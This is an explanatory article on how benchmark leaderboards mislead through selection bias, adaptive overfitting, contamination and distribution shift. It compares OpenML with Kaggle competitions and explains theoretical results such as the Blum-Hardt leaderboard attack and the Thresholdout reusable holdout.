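# Open benchmark platforms and competitive leaderboards: sharing results, reusing test data and the risk of overfitting

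## Test sets, leaderboards and four ways a score can mislead

A machine learning benchmark is a standard test for models, made up of a task, a set of examples with known answers, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of examples that the model gets right. Researchers run many models on the same examples and rank them, and a public ranking is called a leaderboard. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a director there, dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and their rise to popularity to the late 1980s. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network far outdid its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows.

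People share benchmark results on open platforms such as OpenML, where anyone can upload and reuse them, and in competitions such as those on Kaggle, which have hidden answers and a closing date. In both settings, many people learn from the same test examples. This raises two easily confused questions: whether the published scores are higher than the models would get on new cases, and whether the models are ranked correctly.

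### Training, validation and test data

A model learns from training data, but its builders must choose some settings themselves, such as how long to train or how large a correction to make at each step. To choose these settings, called hyperparameters, they train several versions of the model and compare them on a second set of examples, the validation data. They keep the test set, or holdout, out of both stages and use it only to estimate how well the finished model does on new cases.

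In practice, a split's name doesn't reliably show how it is used. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers report ImageNet results on its validation split, and that several widely used code bases also pick their best model on that split. This is test-tuning, which means choosing a model's settings by its score on the same data used to report its results.

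Suppose a finished model has a true accuracy *p*, meaning its accuracy over the whole source of examples. Someone scores it once on *n* examples drawn at random from that source, none of which played any part in building it. Each example then works like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with probability *p*. Luck can push the score up or down, but averaged over all the test sets that might have come out of the draw, the score equals *p*. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The typical size of the luck is the standard error:

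standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a true accuracy of 80% and a test set of 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points, so about 95 test sets in 100 would give a score within 2.5 points of the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. With 10,000 examples, the 95% range is at most one point either side, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculated for their own test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

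All of this depends on the model and the test set being independent, which *Train, Validation, and Test Sets* identifies as the key assumption. Once anyone uses the test examples to choose a model, the coin-toss argument no longer applies to that model's score.

### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose a hundred teams each submit one model to a leaderboard with 1,000 test examples, and every model has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Each score on its own is unbiased, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, but the top score is biased upward because it is selected for being high. If the models make their errors independently, the highest of the hundred scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors, or a little over three points, above the true value. The winner's expected score is therefore about 83%, but on a fresh set of examples it would be 80% again. This gap arises even if no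 team tuned on the test set or saw a question in advance.

The three points are selection bias, the upward error from reporting the best of several noisy scores as if it were the only one. The bias grows slowly with the number of models (about 82% for the best of ten, 84% for the best of a thousand) and shrinks as the test set gets larger. On 10,000 examples, the best of the hundred would score about 81%.

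Small test sets can produce absurd results. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) describes a hypothetical contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. A single guesser has a 0.0002 chance of getting at least 90% right, but among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does so is 0.18. If that happened, the winner's method would appear remarkable.

Real models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about an image. Across 66 models, the average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly, so those images gave no model an advantage over another.

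This lowers the expected best score because the models share part of their luck. An easy draw of examples raises every score together, so it does little to help any one model stand out. In the example above, two independent models with 80% accuracy would agree in this sense on 68% of examples (0.8² + 0.2²). If every pair agrees on 85% instead, the correlation between their scores is about 0.53. The expected excess of the best score is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.53), which reduces it from 3.2 points to about 2.2, so the winner would score about 82%.

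When models share mistakes, the top score on a leaderboard is less inflated on average, but it can still be badly inflated if the test set happens to contain easy examples. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 models with a true accuracy of 90% on 3,000 examples. Shared mistakes lowered the expected top score from 91.7% to 91.4% but nearly doubled its spread, so the upper end of its 95% range stayed at about 92.1%.

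Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the selection bias on SWE-bench Verified, a leaderboard that scores AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks. Their February 2026 snapshot has 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked all the entries again on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leaders' scores were inflated by 0.9 points. The formula for 173 equal and independent models would have given nearly five points. Most of the difference probably arises because few entries are serious candidates for first place (Xu and colleagues put 13 in the leading group), and the rest because entries share mistakes, which the resampling preserves. Still, 0.9 points matters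 on this leaderboard, where seven of the 13 rises in the record during 2025 were smaller than that.

### Feedback, leaked questions and changed data

Selection bias would arise even if the hundred teams had finalized their models before the test set existed, because it doesn't depend on feedback. Adaptive overfitting, by contrast, is the part of a score that comes from fitting the particular test examples through repeated feedback.

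*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a Google blog post, starts from a well-known cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until some colour passes the usual threshold for significance. The scientists select from a list of colours, but competitors on a leaderboard also use each score to decide what to submit next, keeping changes that raise it and dropping changes that lower it. Each round carries a little information about the test examples into the model, so the public score can keep rising while true performance stays the same. Theory treats such adaptive queries as a harder case than a list of models fixed in advance.

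Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model can suffer from it on its first and only submission, since the leak happens before any scoring. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes:

- web crawls that sweep up a benchmark's own files
- blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that discuss its questions
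- collections of questions and answers for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that resemble the benchmark
- deliberate inclusion of test items to raise a score

Removing exact copies of test examples from the training data does not solve the problem, because a paraphrase can leak as much as the original. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) therefore distinguishes three levels: exact copies, examples with the same meaning, and training data from the same distribution as the test. The third level is too broad to count as leakage here, because ordinary benchmarks supply a training set from the same source as the test set, and models are meant to learn from it. Such data becomes a problem when some models have trained on it and others have not.

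Distribution shift is a difference between old and new test data that changes scores without any overfitting. If the new photographs are blurrier or the new questions are longer, accuracy will fall even for a model whose builders never looked at the old test set. The old score can still be correct for the old kind of data, but it is a mistake to expect it to hold for the new kind or to treat the drop as proof of overfitting.

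Recht and colleagues give a decomposition that helps to keep these causes apart. Write *S* for the old test set and *D* for the source it came from, and *S′* and *D′* for the new ones. For any one model:

score on *S* − score on *S′* = (score on *S* − true accuracy on *D*) + (true accuracy on *D* − true accuracy on *D′*) + (true accuracy on *D′* − score on *S′*)

Recht and colleagues call the first bracket the adaptivity gap. The name suits image classifiers of that period but is too narrow in general, because selection bias and contamination also raise a score on *S* above the true accuracy on *D*. The middle bracket is distribution shift, and the last is sampling error in the new test set, whose likely size follows from the standard error. If the new examples come from exactly the same source as the old, the middle bracket is zero, and the difference in scores is the first bracket plus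 the sampling error in the new test set. "Generalisation gap" here means that whole difference, although Recht and colleagues use the name for the last bracket alone. People who rebuild a test set can seldom be sure that the middle bracket is zero. Recht and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate shift from adaptation for a single model, so they compared many models of different ages. Later models had more chances to adapt to the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should have made their scores fall further on the new one.

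### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

Inflated scores do not always make a ranking wrong. If an easy test set adds five points to every model's score, the models still rank in the correct order. The ranking becomes unreliable when some scores are inflated more than others, or when the true differences between models are small relative to the noise.

Fregonara and colleagues call it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data, because only the first benefits from chance features of the test examples. When they tuned every model on the test set, scores rose but the order barely changed. Contamination is a greater threat to rankings because one developer's training data may contain the test questions while a rival's does not, and the leaderboard will not show it.

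Noise can put models in the wrong order even without bias. If two models have true accuracies of 80.5% and 80% and agree on 85% of examples, the weaker one will score higher on a test set of 1,000 about a third of the time. (Shared mistakes help here too, because they cancel out in the difference between the scores.) A good new model is even less likely to stand out when it has many competitors. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation, a model with a true accuracy of about 91.1% had only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the expected top score among 1,000 independent models with a true accuracy of 90%.

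The two problems can therefore vary separately on real leaderboards. On WildBench, which scores responses to requests from real users, Xu and colleagues estimated that selection inflated the top score by only 0.09 points, yet they could not tell which of the top two models was better. On SWE-bench Verified, each of the tied leaders ranked first in about 30% of the resampled rankings, and the third-placed entry ranked first in 26%.

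Hardt (2026) argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the measurement of how well each one performs. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he says that accuracies don't carry over even between similar datasets, but the order of models carries over surprisingly well. His group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset built to match ImageNet in scale and number of classes but differ in everything else. Its images came from a noisy web crawl and were not curated by people. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the ranking of popular image-recognition designs and the relative improvement of each design over earlier ones were exactly the same on both datasets.

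This evidence is impressive, but it supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. The researchers trained each design from scratch on the new data, so the experiment compares designs under equal training. Leaderboard visitors usually compare finished models, whose training data may differ in unknown ways. Hardt accepts that this threatens the rankings of language models, and suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing. He also concedes that rankings which pool many tasks are less stable, and that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. A hospital also needs the score, not just the ranking, to judge whether the best available model is good enough to use.

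If Hardt's thesis is right, models that people have compared for years on the same examples should score lower on fresh data but keep their order. Changes of order near the top would count against it most, because people use leaderboards to choose among the top models.

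## How open result-sharing platforms differ from competitions

How much a researcher can learn from a test set depends on what the platform releases. OpenML provides every test example with its answer and publishes the results users submit. A Kaggle competition hides the answers and returns one score for each submission. The same experiment therefore leaves a different record on each site, and its scores can become inflated in different ways.

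### An experiment on OpenML

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, recognises capital letters from measurements of their printed shapes. Its two main hyperparameters are C, which controls how heavily training penalises mistakes, and gamma, which controls how far the influence of each training example reaches. OpenML already has a suitable dataset called "letter".

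Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025), in *OpenML*, a review of the platform's first ten years by its own developers, divide such an experiment into five kinds of object:

- dataset: the table of examples, with a description, an author and a licence
- task: what to predict, how to evaluate the predictions, and which examples are for training and which for testing
- flow: the algorithm or script, with its hyperparameters and the software it needs
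- run: the result of applying one flow to one task, including the settings, predictions and scores
- collection: a set of tasks (called a benchmarking suite) or a set of runs (called a study)

The researcher picks the existing task for the letter data, which fixes the split. Their software downloads the data and the split, trains the classifier on their own computer, predicts the test examples and uploads the predictions with the flow and its settings. OpenML's server then computes accuracy and several other measures. This prevents differences between users' scoring code from affecting the comparison.

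OpenML's founders had practical reasons for leaving the training to users. Vanschoren, van Rijn and colleagues (2014) explain in *OpenML* that some earlier benchmarking services ran every algorithm on their own servers, so researchers had to rewrite their code to fit. The founders' own earlier database accepted results from anyone, but people had to transcribe them into XML, a structured text format. OpenML instead offered plug-ins that handled downloads and uploads for common machine learning software.

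Many OpenML tasks use ten-fold cross-validation. The task divides the examples into ten parts, and the user trains on nine and predicts the tenth, repeating this until every part has served once as test data. Each example is also training data in the other nine rounds, so the user must have its label. Test labels on OpenML are therefore public, and users can score their own models as often as they like before uploading anything, so the number of uploaded runs is a lower limit on how often people have scored models on the test data.

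In the 2014 design, each run also has a flag showing whether the user kept the default settings, tried them as one step in a sweep over many values, or found them through a search inside the training data. The flag helps with selection bias, because the best run from a sweep of 200 is not comparable with a single run whose settings were chosen using only training data. But the server relies on users to report this honestly.

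### The same experiment in a Kaggle competition

Now suppose a company offers the letter data as a competition on Kaggle. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded the site in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). Competitors receive training examples with labels and test examples without them.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure for a Kaggle competition. Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part and shuffles them together, so competitors should not know which part an example belongs to. Competitors upload predictions for the whole test set. The server scores both parts but shows only the public score, which updates the public leaderboard. When the competition closes, Kaggle releases the private scores, which decide the winners.

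*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that the private part is needed because competitors could otherwise use repeated submissions to reconstruct the test labels. The public part can also be very small. Roelofs and colleagues list 300 public test images and 9,700 private ones for a Kaggle contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points on the public part and 0.4 on the private part. A one-point rise on that public leaderboard would therefore be very weak evidence that a model had improved.

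Kaggle usually splits the two parts at random, but by date in forecasting contests, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for competitors. In some contests, Kaggle withholds even the unlabelled test examples. Competitors see a few samples and submit code, and Kaggle swaps in the real test set when the code runs. The code runs on an isolated system without network access, so the test data cannot leak out, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written at Kaggle.

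According to Packt, each contest also has rules on how many submissions a competitor may make per day, how many final entries they may choose, whether they may use outside data and who can win a prize. The choice of final entries matters because private scores are noisy too, so taking each team's best private score would reintroduce selection bias.

DrivenData, another competition platform, has run contests in which it automatically selects each competitor's best private score. In a forum thread, *Will there be a hidden private test set*, a competitor objects that extra submissions then raise the chance of winning. The reply cites a limit of three submissions a day. According to a reply in another thread, *Increase submissions limit*, some DrivenData contests instead count only the last submission or a fixed number that competitors choose.

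A daily limit alone does not remove the problem. Suppose a team makes three submissions a day for 60 days, all with a true accuracy of 80% and so similar that any two are both right or both wrong on 95% of examples. If the private part of the test set has 1,000 examples, the best of the 180 private scores would on average be about 1.4 points too high. If the team had to choose two final entries without seeing their private scores, the better of those two scores would on average be only about 0.3 points too high.

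A competition's closing date may shut out good methods that arrive later. Sculley and colleagues reply that whenever they combined the submissions to a contest, the result was little or no better than the top entries, so competitors had already extracted nearly all the signal in the data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because combining existing entries cannot show what an untried method would achieve.

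### The two designs side by side

| | OpenML | Kaggle competition |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the test labels? | Everyone: they come with the dataset | The organiser and Kaggle, unless the organiser later releases them |
| Who sees which scores? | Everyone sees all uploaded runs, and users can score their own models privately without limit | Everyone sees the public leaderboard, but competitors see private scores only after the close |
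| Does a record of failed attempts survive? | Only if the user uploads them | Yes for every submission, but not for trials on a competitor's own machine |
| Do people share code? | Each run links to a flow, which describes the algorithm and may include its code | Competitors may share during the contest, and the rules often require some sharing |
| What earns a reward? | Citations and reuse of data, code and results | Private rank, through prizes and medals, and recognition for useful contributions |
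| What remains afterwards? | Data, labels, splits, settings, predictions and scores, with the task still open | The final ranking, submission scores, and public code and discussion |

Kaggle publishes Meta Kaggle, a dataset about its competitions and submissions that includes the scores of losing entries. Roelofs and colleagues used it to estimate adaptive overfitting by comparing public with private scores in 120 competitions. OpenML's records do not allow the same check because the platform has no private leaderboards, as Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020) point out in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*. There is therefore no unused part of the test data on which to score the same models again.

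OpenML stores individual predictions, which Meta Kaggle lacks. With these, anyone can calculate a new measure for an old run or see how often two models make the same mistakes. Bischl and colleagues cite a study that classified algorithms by how closely their stored predictions agreed. Roelofs and colleagues, by contrast, left open the question of overfitting in regression contests (where models predict a number, not a category), partly because answering it would probably require individual predictions.

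A competition organiser who wants others to reuse the data must decide whether to release the labels. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe this choice in HiggsML, a 2014 Kaggle contest to separate simulated particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson from those that did not. Competitors had 250,000 labelled collisions. After the contest, the organisers hesitated but published all 818,238 with their labels, holding none back. Later researchers had more than three times as much labelled data as the competitors, but nobody could independently check their models for overfitting.

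The winning HiggsML entry scored 3.81 on the contest's measure, the expected statistical significance of a discovery. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin think later claims of much higher scores are most likely the result of overtraining. They also report that a thorough later study matched the winning score with much faster training, which gives some support to Sculley and colleagues' view that competitions extract most of the available signal.

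### Rivalry and sharing

In 2014, Vanschoren and colleagues called platforms such as Kaggle "adversarial rather than collaborative" because competitors typically did not share code during a contest. Their paper opens with a similar case, in which Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as an anagram so that he could claim priority without helping his rivals.

This was a reasonable description of the incentives, but HiggsML was a counterexample that same year. Early in the contest, Tianqi Chen and Bing Xu released XGBoost, their new program for building many small decision trees in sequence, and helped others use it. They finished 45th, but many competitors used the program, including some in the top ten, and the jury gave Chen and Xu a special prize. XGBoost later became one of the main tools in Kaggle competitions. A physicist in the contest also shared a new estimate of a particle's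 mass, which significantly improved most competitors' results but not the leaders'.

Kaggle has since added many more ways to share. Bönisch and Losaria describe how it grew from a contest site into one with forums, public datasets, models and notebooks, which combine code with its output. The oldest notebook in the archive they studied dates from March 2015, after the OpenML founders made their criticism. They count about 5.9 million notebooks in the archive, but this seems to include successive versions of the same notebook, since they give a total of about 1.5 million when comparing programming languages.

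Sculley and colleagues say that competitions encourage or often require people to share code, data and experimental details, including failures. They report a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured Kaggle competition in the preceding year. Competitors clearly collaborate, but neither the messages nor the shared notebooks show whether leading teams reveal their best ideas before the deadline, when sharing them could lose the team a prize.

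By 2025, OpenML's developers had softened their criticism. Bischl and colleagues accept that competition can be a good motivator, but warn that it can also hide intermediate steps, negative results and small improvements. The two platforms now cooperate by linking datasets that both host, and they helped create Croissant, a common format for describing datasets.

Some designs change the incentives directly. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe RAMP, a platform from the Paris-Saclay Center for Data Science that runs events in two phases. Participants first compete, then share their approaches and form teams to build a better solution. Vanschoren and colleagues proposed a collaborative leaderboard for OpenML that would credit everyone whose solution had been in, say, the top three at any time, or show who had caused the largest jumps in performance. A contributor whose idea others quickly improved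 would still get credit.

### Reusing stored results

The researcher with the letter data may not need to run an experiment. Bischl and colleagues give a short script that downloads the stored runs of one support vector machine flow on the letter task and plots hundreds of them by their values of C and gamma, with colour showing accuracy. The plot shows which combinations work well and how sensitive the classifier is to each setting.

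Picking the best point on such a plot and reporting its accuracy as the expected performance on new letters is test-tuning. The points also reflect the settings that earlier users happened to try. Bischl and colleagues warn that OpenML results need careful interpretation because of "optimization bias", and that findings depend heavily on how people chose the tasks and settings. It is safer to use runs on many other datasets to learn which settings usually work, then evaluate the chosen settings on data that played no part in the choice.

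Stored results can also save a great deal of computing. Bischl and colleagues give several examples:

- Purucker and colleagues used stored predictions to compare methods for combining models, at a fraction of the usual cost.
- Van Rijn and Hutter used results from many datasets to find out which hyperparameters most need tuning.
- Binder and colleagues collected more than four million evaluations of seven algorithms on up to 119 datasets. Other researchers then used them to build a test bed for hyperparameter search methods.

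People can also find things they were not looking for. Vanschoren and colleagues noticed in the stored runs that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, sometimes became less accurate as it gained trees. They had expected accuracy to rise or level off. A paper reporting only the best forest would have hidden this pattern, which is a good reason to keep poor results too.

### How much people use OpenML

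OpenML reports more than 25,000 datasets, 15 million experiments and 10,000 active users. The dataset count overstates how varied the collection is, because users uploaded over 17,000 drug-discovery datasets in 2016 alone. The survey by Bischl and colleagues is a better guide to OpenML's scientific use. They found 1,789 papers citing its main publications and analysed 1,528 of them, after excluding some papers, including all those from 2025 because the year was still in progress.

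| What the paper did | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of these with a core OpenML contributor as co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used datasets | 1,127 | 73.8% | 11.0% |
| Used benchmarking suites | 194 | 12.7% | 27.8% |
| Used stored experimental results | 66 | 4.3% | 28.8% |
| Uploaded experimental results | 27 | 1.8% | 74.1% |
| Only cited OpenML | 319 | 20.9% | 7.2% |

Bischl and colleagues say that OpenML has inspired over 1,500 publications, but 319 of these only cite it. Most of the others use it as a library of datasets. Only 27 papers uploaded experimental results, and about 20 of those had a core contributor among their authors, so around seven came from outside the team in more than a decade. Reuse of results is more common but still rare, with about 47 papers from outside the team. Vanschoren and colleagues had hoped that citations and visible credit would lead scientists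 to share their experiments. The survey suggests that these rewards have been too weak.

OpenML-CC18, the best-known of the benchmarking suites, has 72 classification tasks chosen by criteria such as dataset size. A researcher who reports results on the whole suite cannot select only the datasets that favour a new method, and others can compare their own results on identical splits. But every user works with the same public test labels, so this standardisation also concentrates test-set reuse on those 72 tasks.

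### The limits its developers admit

Bischl and colleagues explain why so few people upload results. A user must link each run to a registered task and flow, which can be a substantial hurdle, and doing so brings little professional reward. Most researchers put their results in a paper instead.

Old experiments are also hard to repeat. OpenML records the software that a flow needs, but newer versions of that software may not load the flow. Packing the original software into a container, which can run on another machine, solves much of the problem. But if the container has to download its data from OpenML, it may fail once the servers change. Researchers can avoid this by packing the data in as well. Otherwise, OpenML's servers must keep handling old requests as they did before. The team guaranteed this for a while but found it too much work for a volunteer project. Most of the project's support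 comes in kind, such as servers from universities and working hours from academics, and it has struggled to fund full-time developers.

Open uploading also lets in errors. OpenML has no formal review before publication, so a dataset may have a misleading description or a task may name the wrong column as its target. Users may also let test data leak into training, or try many random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) and keep the one with the highest accuracy. Bischl and colleagues recommend curated collections because someone has checked their contents.

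They say that reusing the same data could lead to adaptive overfitting, but that they know of no documented case. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenML has no private test data with which to detect it. They are more worried about foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of data that can memorise public datasets. Some models for tabular data, including TabDPT, train on OpenML datasets directly, so a fair test of such a model must leave out every dataset it has already seen.

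Sculley and colleagues go much further, arguing that for generative AI, people should treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. They would choose protection from leaks over reproducibility where the two conflict. Their argument is strongest for language models trained on huge web crawls and matters less for the support vector machine in the letter experiment, which learns only from the training examples the researcher gives it.

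### Platforms that mix the two designs

Papers with Code gathered published results without running a contest. It linked research papers to their code and kept a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and measure, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, a site that hopes to replace it. Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025, the same month that Bischl and colleagues named it as a platform they hoped to connect with OpenML. The address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The leaderboards are gone, although Coursera notes that the data remain public. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face wrote in 2026 that he was reviving the idea with AI agents that read papers and build leaderboards, and that he checked the results himself.

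Hugging Face has also retired its own Open LLM Leaderboard, on which its team evaluated and ranked open language models. The user burtenshaw reported this on the site in March 2025 and pointed readers to community-run leaderboards. The *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* on Hugging Face still holds more than 7,000 datasets, including past results.

Hugging Face replaced central ranking with a more distributed system in February 2026. According to its *Community Evals* (2026), a benchmark's dataset page can now host a leaderboard, scores are stored with each model, and anyone can propose a result. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that each benchmark has a file specifying how to run the evaluation and that the site keeps a history of submissions. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to download the rankings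 with a program.

Hugging Face gives a badge to results that it has verified as reproducible. Verification should catch false or careless reporting, but it does not protect against overfitting or contamination, because a model that has memorised the test questions will get the same inflated score every time someone runs it.

Every Eval Ever, a shared repository launched in 2026, is closer to OpenML's original idea. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that it covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It collects results from papers, leaderboards and evaluation software in one format and records who ran each test and with what settings, where known. Contributors cannot change an accepted record, but they can add a correction or retraction.

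Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, people have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they used different evaluation software. OpenML removes one source of such disagreements by computing scores from uploaded predictions on a common server. Every Eval Ever receives results that have already been scored, so it can only document the disagreements.

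Some standing leaderboards hide their test labels, as competitions do. GLUE, a 2018 collection of English language-understanding tasks, gave researchers unlabelled test examples and scored their predictions on a server. Because such a leaderboard has no closing date, there is no natural time to reveal a private ranking, and each new score gives researchers more feedback on the same hidden labels.

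A server of this kind also needs an operator for as long as people want to use the benchmark. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025, keeping past results visible but accepting no new submissions. When a server closes this way and its operator does not release the labels, researchers can still read the old scores but can no longer test new models against them.

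## What theory says about asking the same test set many times

Even when a server hides its test labels, every score it returns reveals some information about them. Over the past decade, computer scientists have worked out how much a determined competitor can learn this way, and have designed rules for releasing scores so that they reveal less. Most of their results concern the worst case, in which someone chooses every submission to make the leaderboard as misleading as possible. The results depend mainly on the number of test examples, *n*, and the number of models scored on them, *k*.

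### Models fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far a test score is likely to be from the true accuracy. For a single model that nobody chose by looking at the test set:

probability that the score is off by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2ε²*n*)

Now suppose there are *k* models, all fixed before anyone draws the test set. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is called the union bound. So the chance that any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most *k* times the figure above. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives:

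ε = √( ln(40*k*) / (2*n*) )

With 4,000 test examples, ε is 2.1 percentage points for one model, 3.5 for 400 models and 4.7 for a million. The error is of order √(log *k* / *n*), so one test set can evaluate a huge number of models as long as nobody uses the scores to design them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error of smaller order, even when nobody uses the scores this way.

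### Where the argument fails

Once a researcher uses the first model's score to design the second, the second model depends on the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. The union bound still holds, but the individual probabilities it would add up are no longer valid.

The argument can be repaired, but the guarantee becomes weaker. Suppose the researcher has a complete plan that specifies the next model for every possible history of scores. This plan is a branching tree of models, fixed before anyone draws the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model in the tree and the union bound can cover them all. However, the tree may be enormous. If each of 400 submissions gets only a yes or a no, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible final models, and the guarantee for the final model on 4,000 examples weakens from 2.1 points to 19. If each submission gets an exact score,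 it weakens to 64 points, which is useless.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show more generally that the fewer bits it takes to write down all the feedback, the safer the test set is. With *k* exact scores, the worst-case error is at most of order √(*k*/*n*), up to logarithms. The number of models is no longer inside a logarithm, so this bound is much larger when *k* is large.

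### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

An upper limit like this could simply be too pessimistic, but Blum and Hardt found an attack that comes close to it. Suppose a contest asks for *n* yes/no labels. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

1. Submit *k* answer sheets, each filled in by tossing a coin for every question.
2. Invert every sheet that scores below 50%, changing each yes to no and each no to yes.
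3. For each question, give the answer that most of the resulting sheets give, and submit that as the final sheet.

With *k* = 400 and *n* = 4,000, a random sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.79 points. Step 2 moves any score below 50% to the same distance above it, so 49.2% becomes 50.8%. The original scores are approximately normally distributed, so their average distance from 50% is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. The average score after step 2 is therefore about 50.63%.

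That small advantage adds up in the vote. On any one question, each of the 400 sheets is right with probability 0.5063, so about 202.5 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right if more than 200 are, and this threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. The normal curve puts the chance at 60%. In general, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

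expected score of the final sheet = Φ( √(2*k* / (π*n*)) ) ≈ ½ + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*)

The final sheet therefore scores about 60% on the test set. On new questions it scores 50%, because the sheets' advantage came entirely from chance agreement with the 4,000 scored labels. Selection bias alone would have inflated the score much less, since the best single sheet out of 400 would score about 52.3%.

Blum and Hardt's original version discards the sheets that score below half, which loses the information in them and gives about 57%. The code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) inverts those sheets instead.

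The usual defences on competition sites only slow the attack. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted for the public leaderboard, and the attacker did not need to know which ones. Rounding the scores does not help much, because the attacker only needs to know roughly whether a sheet beat 50%. Blum and Hardt's proof covers any scores accurate to within 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 points here, while Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. A limit of three submissions a day would stretch the attack to more than four months. The private leaderboard does protect the final ranking, because the sheets are still guesses on the private labels.

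Hardt also tried a more general version on a simulation of the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest about hospital stays that ran from 2011 to 2013. The attacker creates mixtures of two different submissions by picking each patient's prediction at random from one or the other. The attacker keeps the mixtures that score better than the average of the two originals, then gives each patient the prediction that most of those mixtures used. Hardt estimated that about 700 submissions could have lifted a competitor from 146th place to sixth on the public leaderboard.

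These ranks are only illustrative, because Hardt did not have the real labels. In his notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*, he generated artificial labels from a simple model fitted to two published benchmark scores, then added random errors to those labels to make the starting submissions. He also mistakenly treated the score of an all-zero submission as an average of squared values, when the contest's formula takes the square root of that average.

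### The reusable holdout

The attack works because every score tells the competitor something new about the hidden labels. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that usually reveals almost nothing. Researchers can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through Thresholdout. When they ask how accurate a model is, the procedure runs as follows:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
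2. If the two are within a threshold of each other, such as four points, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout accuracy plus a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In step 2, researchers learn only that the training score is about right. In step 3, they learn that the model has overfitted the training data, and they see the holdout score only with noise added. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so researchers cannot tell exactly which side of it a model fell on.

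The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that replacing any single holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer. Someone who sees only these answers therefore cannot fit a model closely to particular holdout examples. The protection weakens gradually as answers accumulate, but it holds even when each question depends on earlier answers.

This allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the holdout size *n*, as long as the number of times researchers overfit grows more slowly than *n*². A stricter limit applies to procedures that must answer every question accurately. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs, based on standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient procedure can do this for more than about *n*² adaptively chosen questions.

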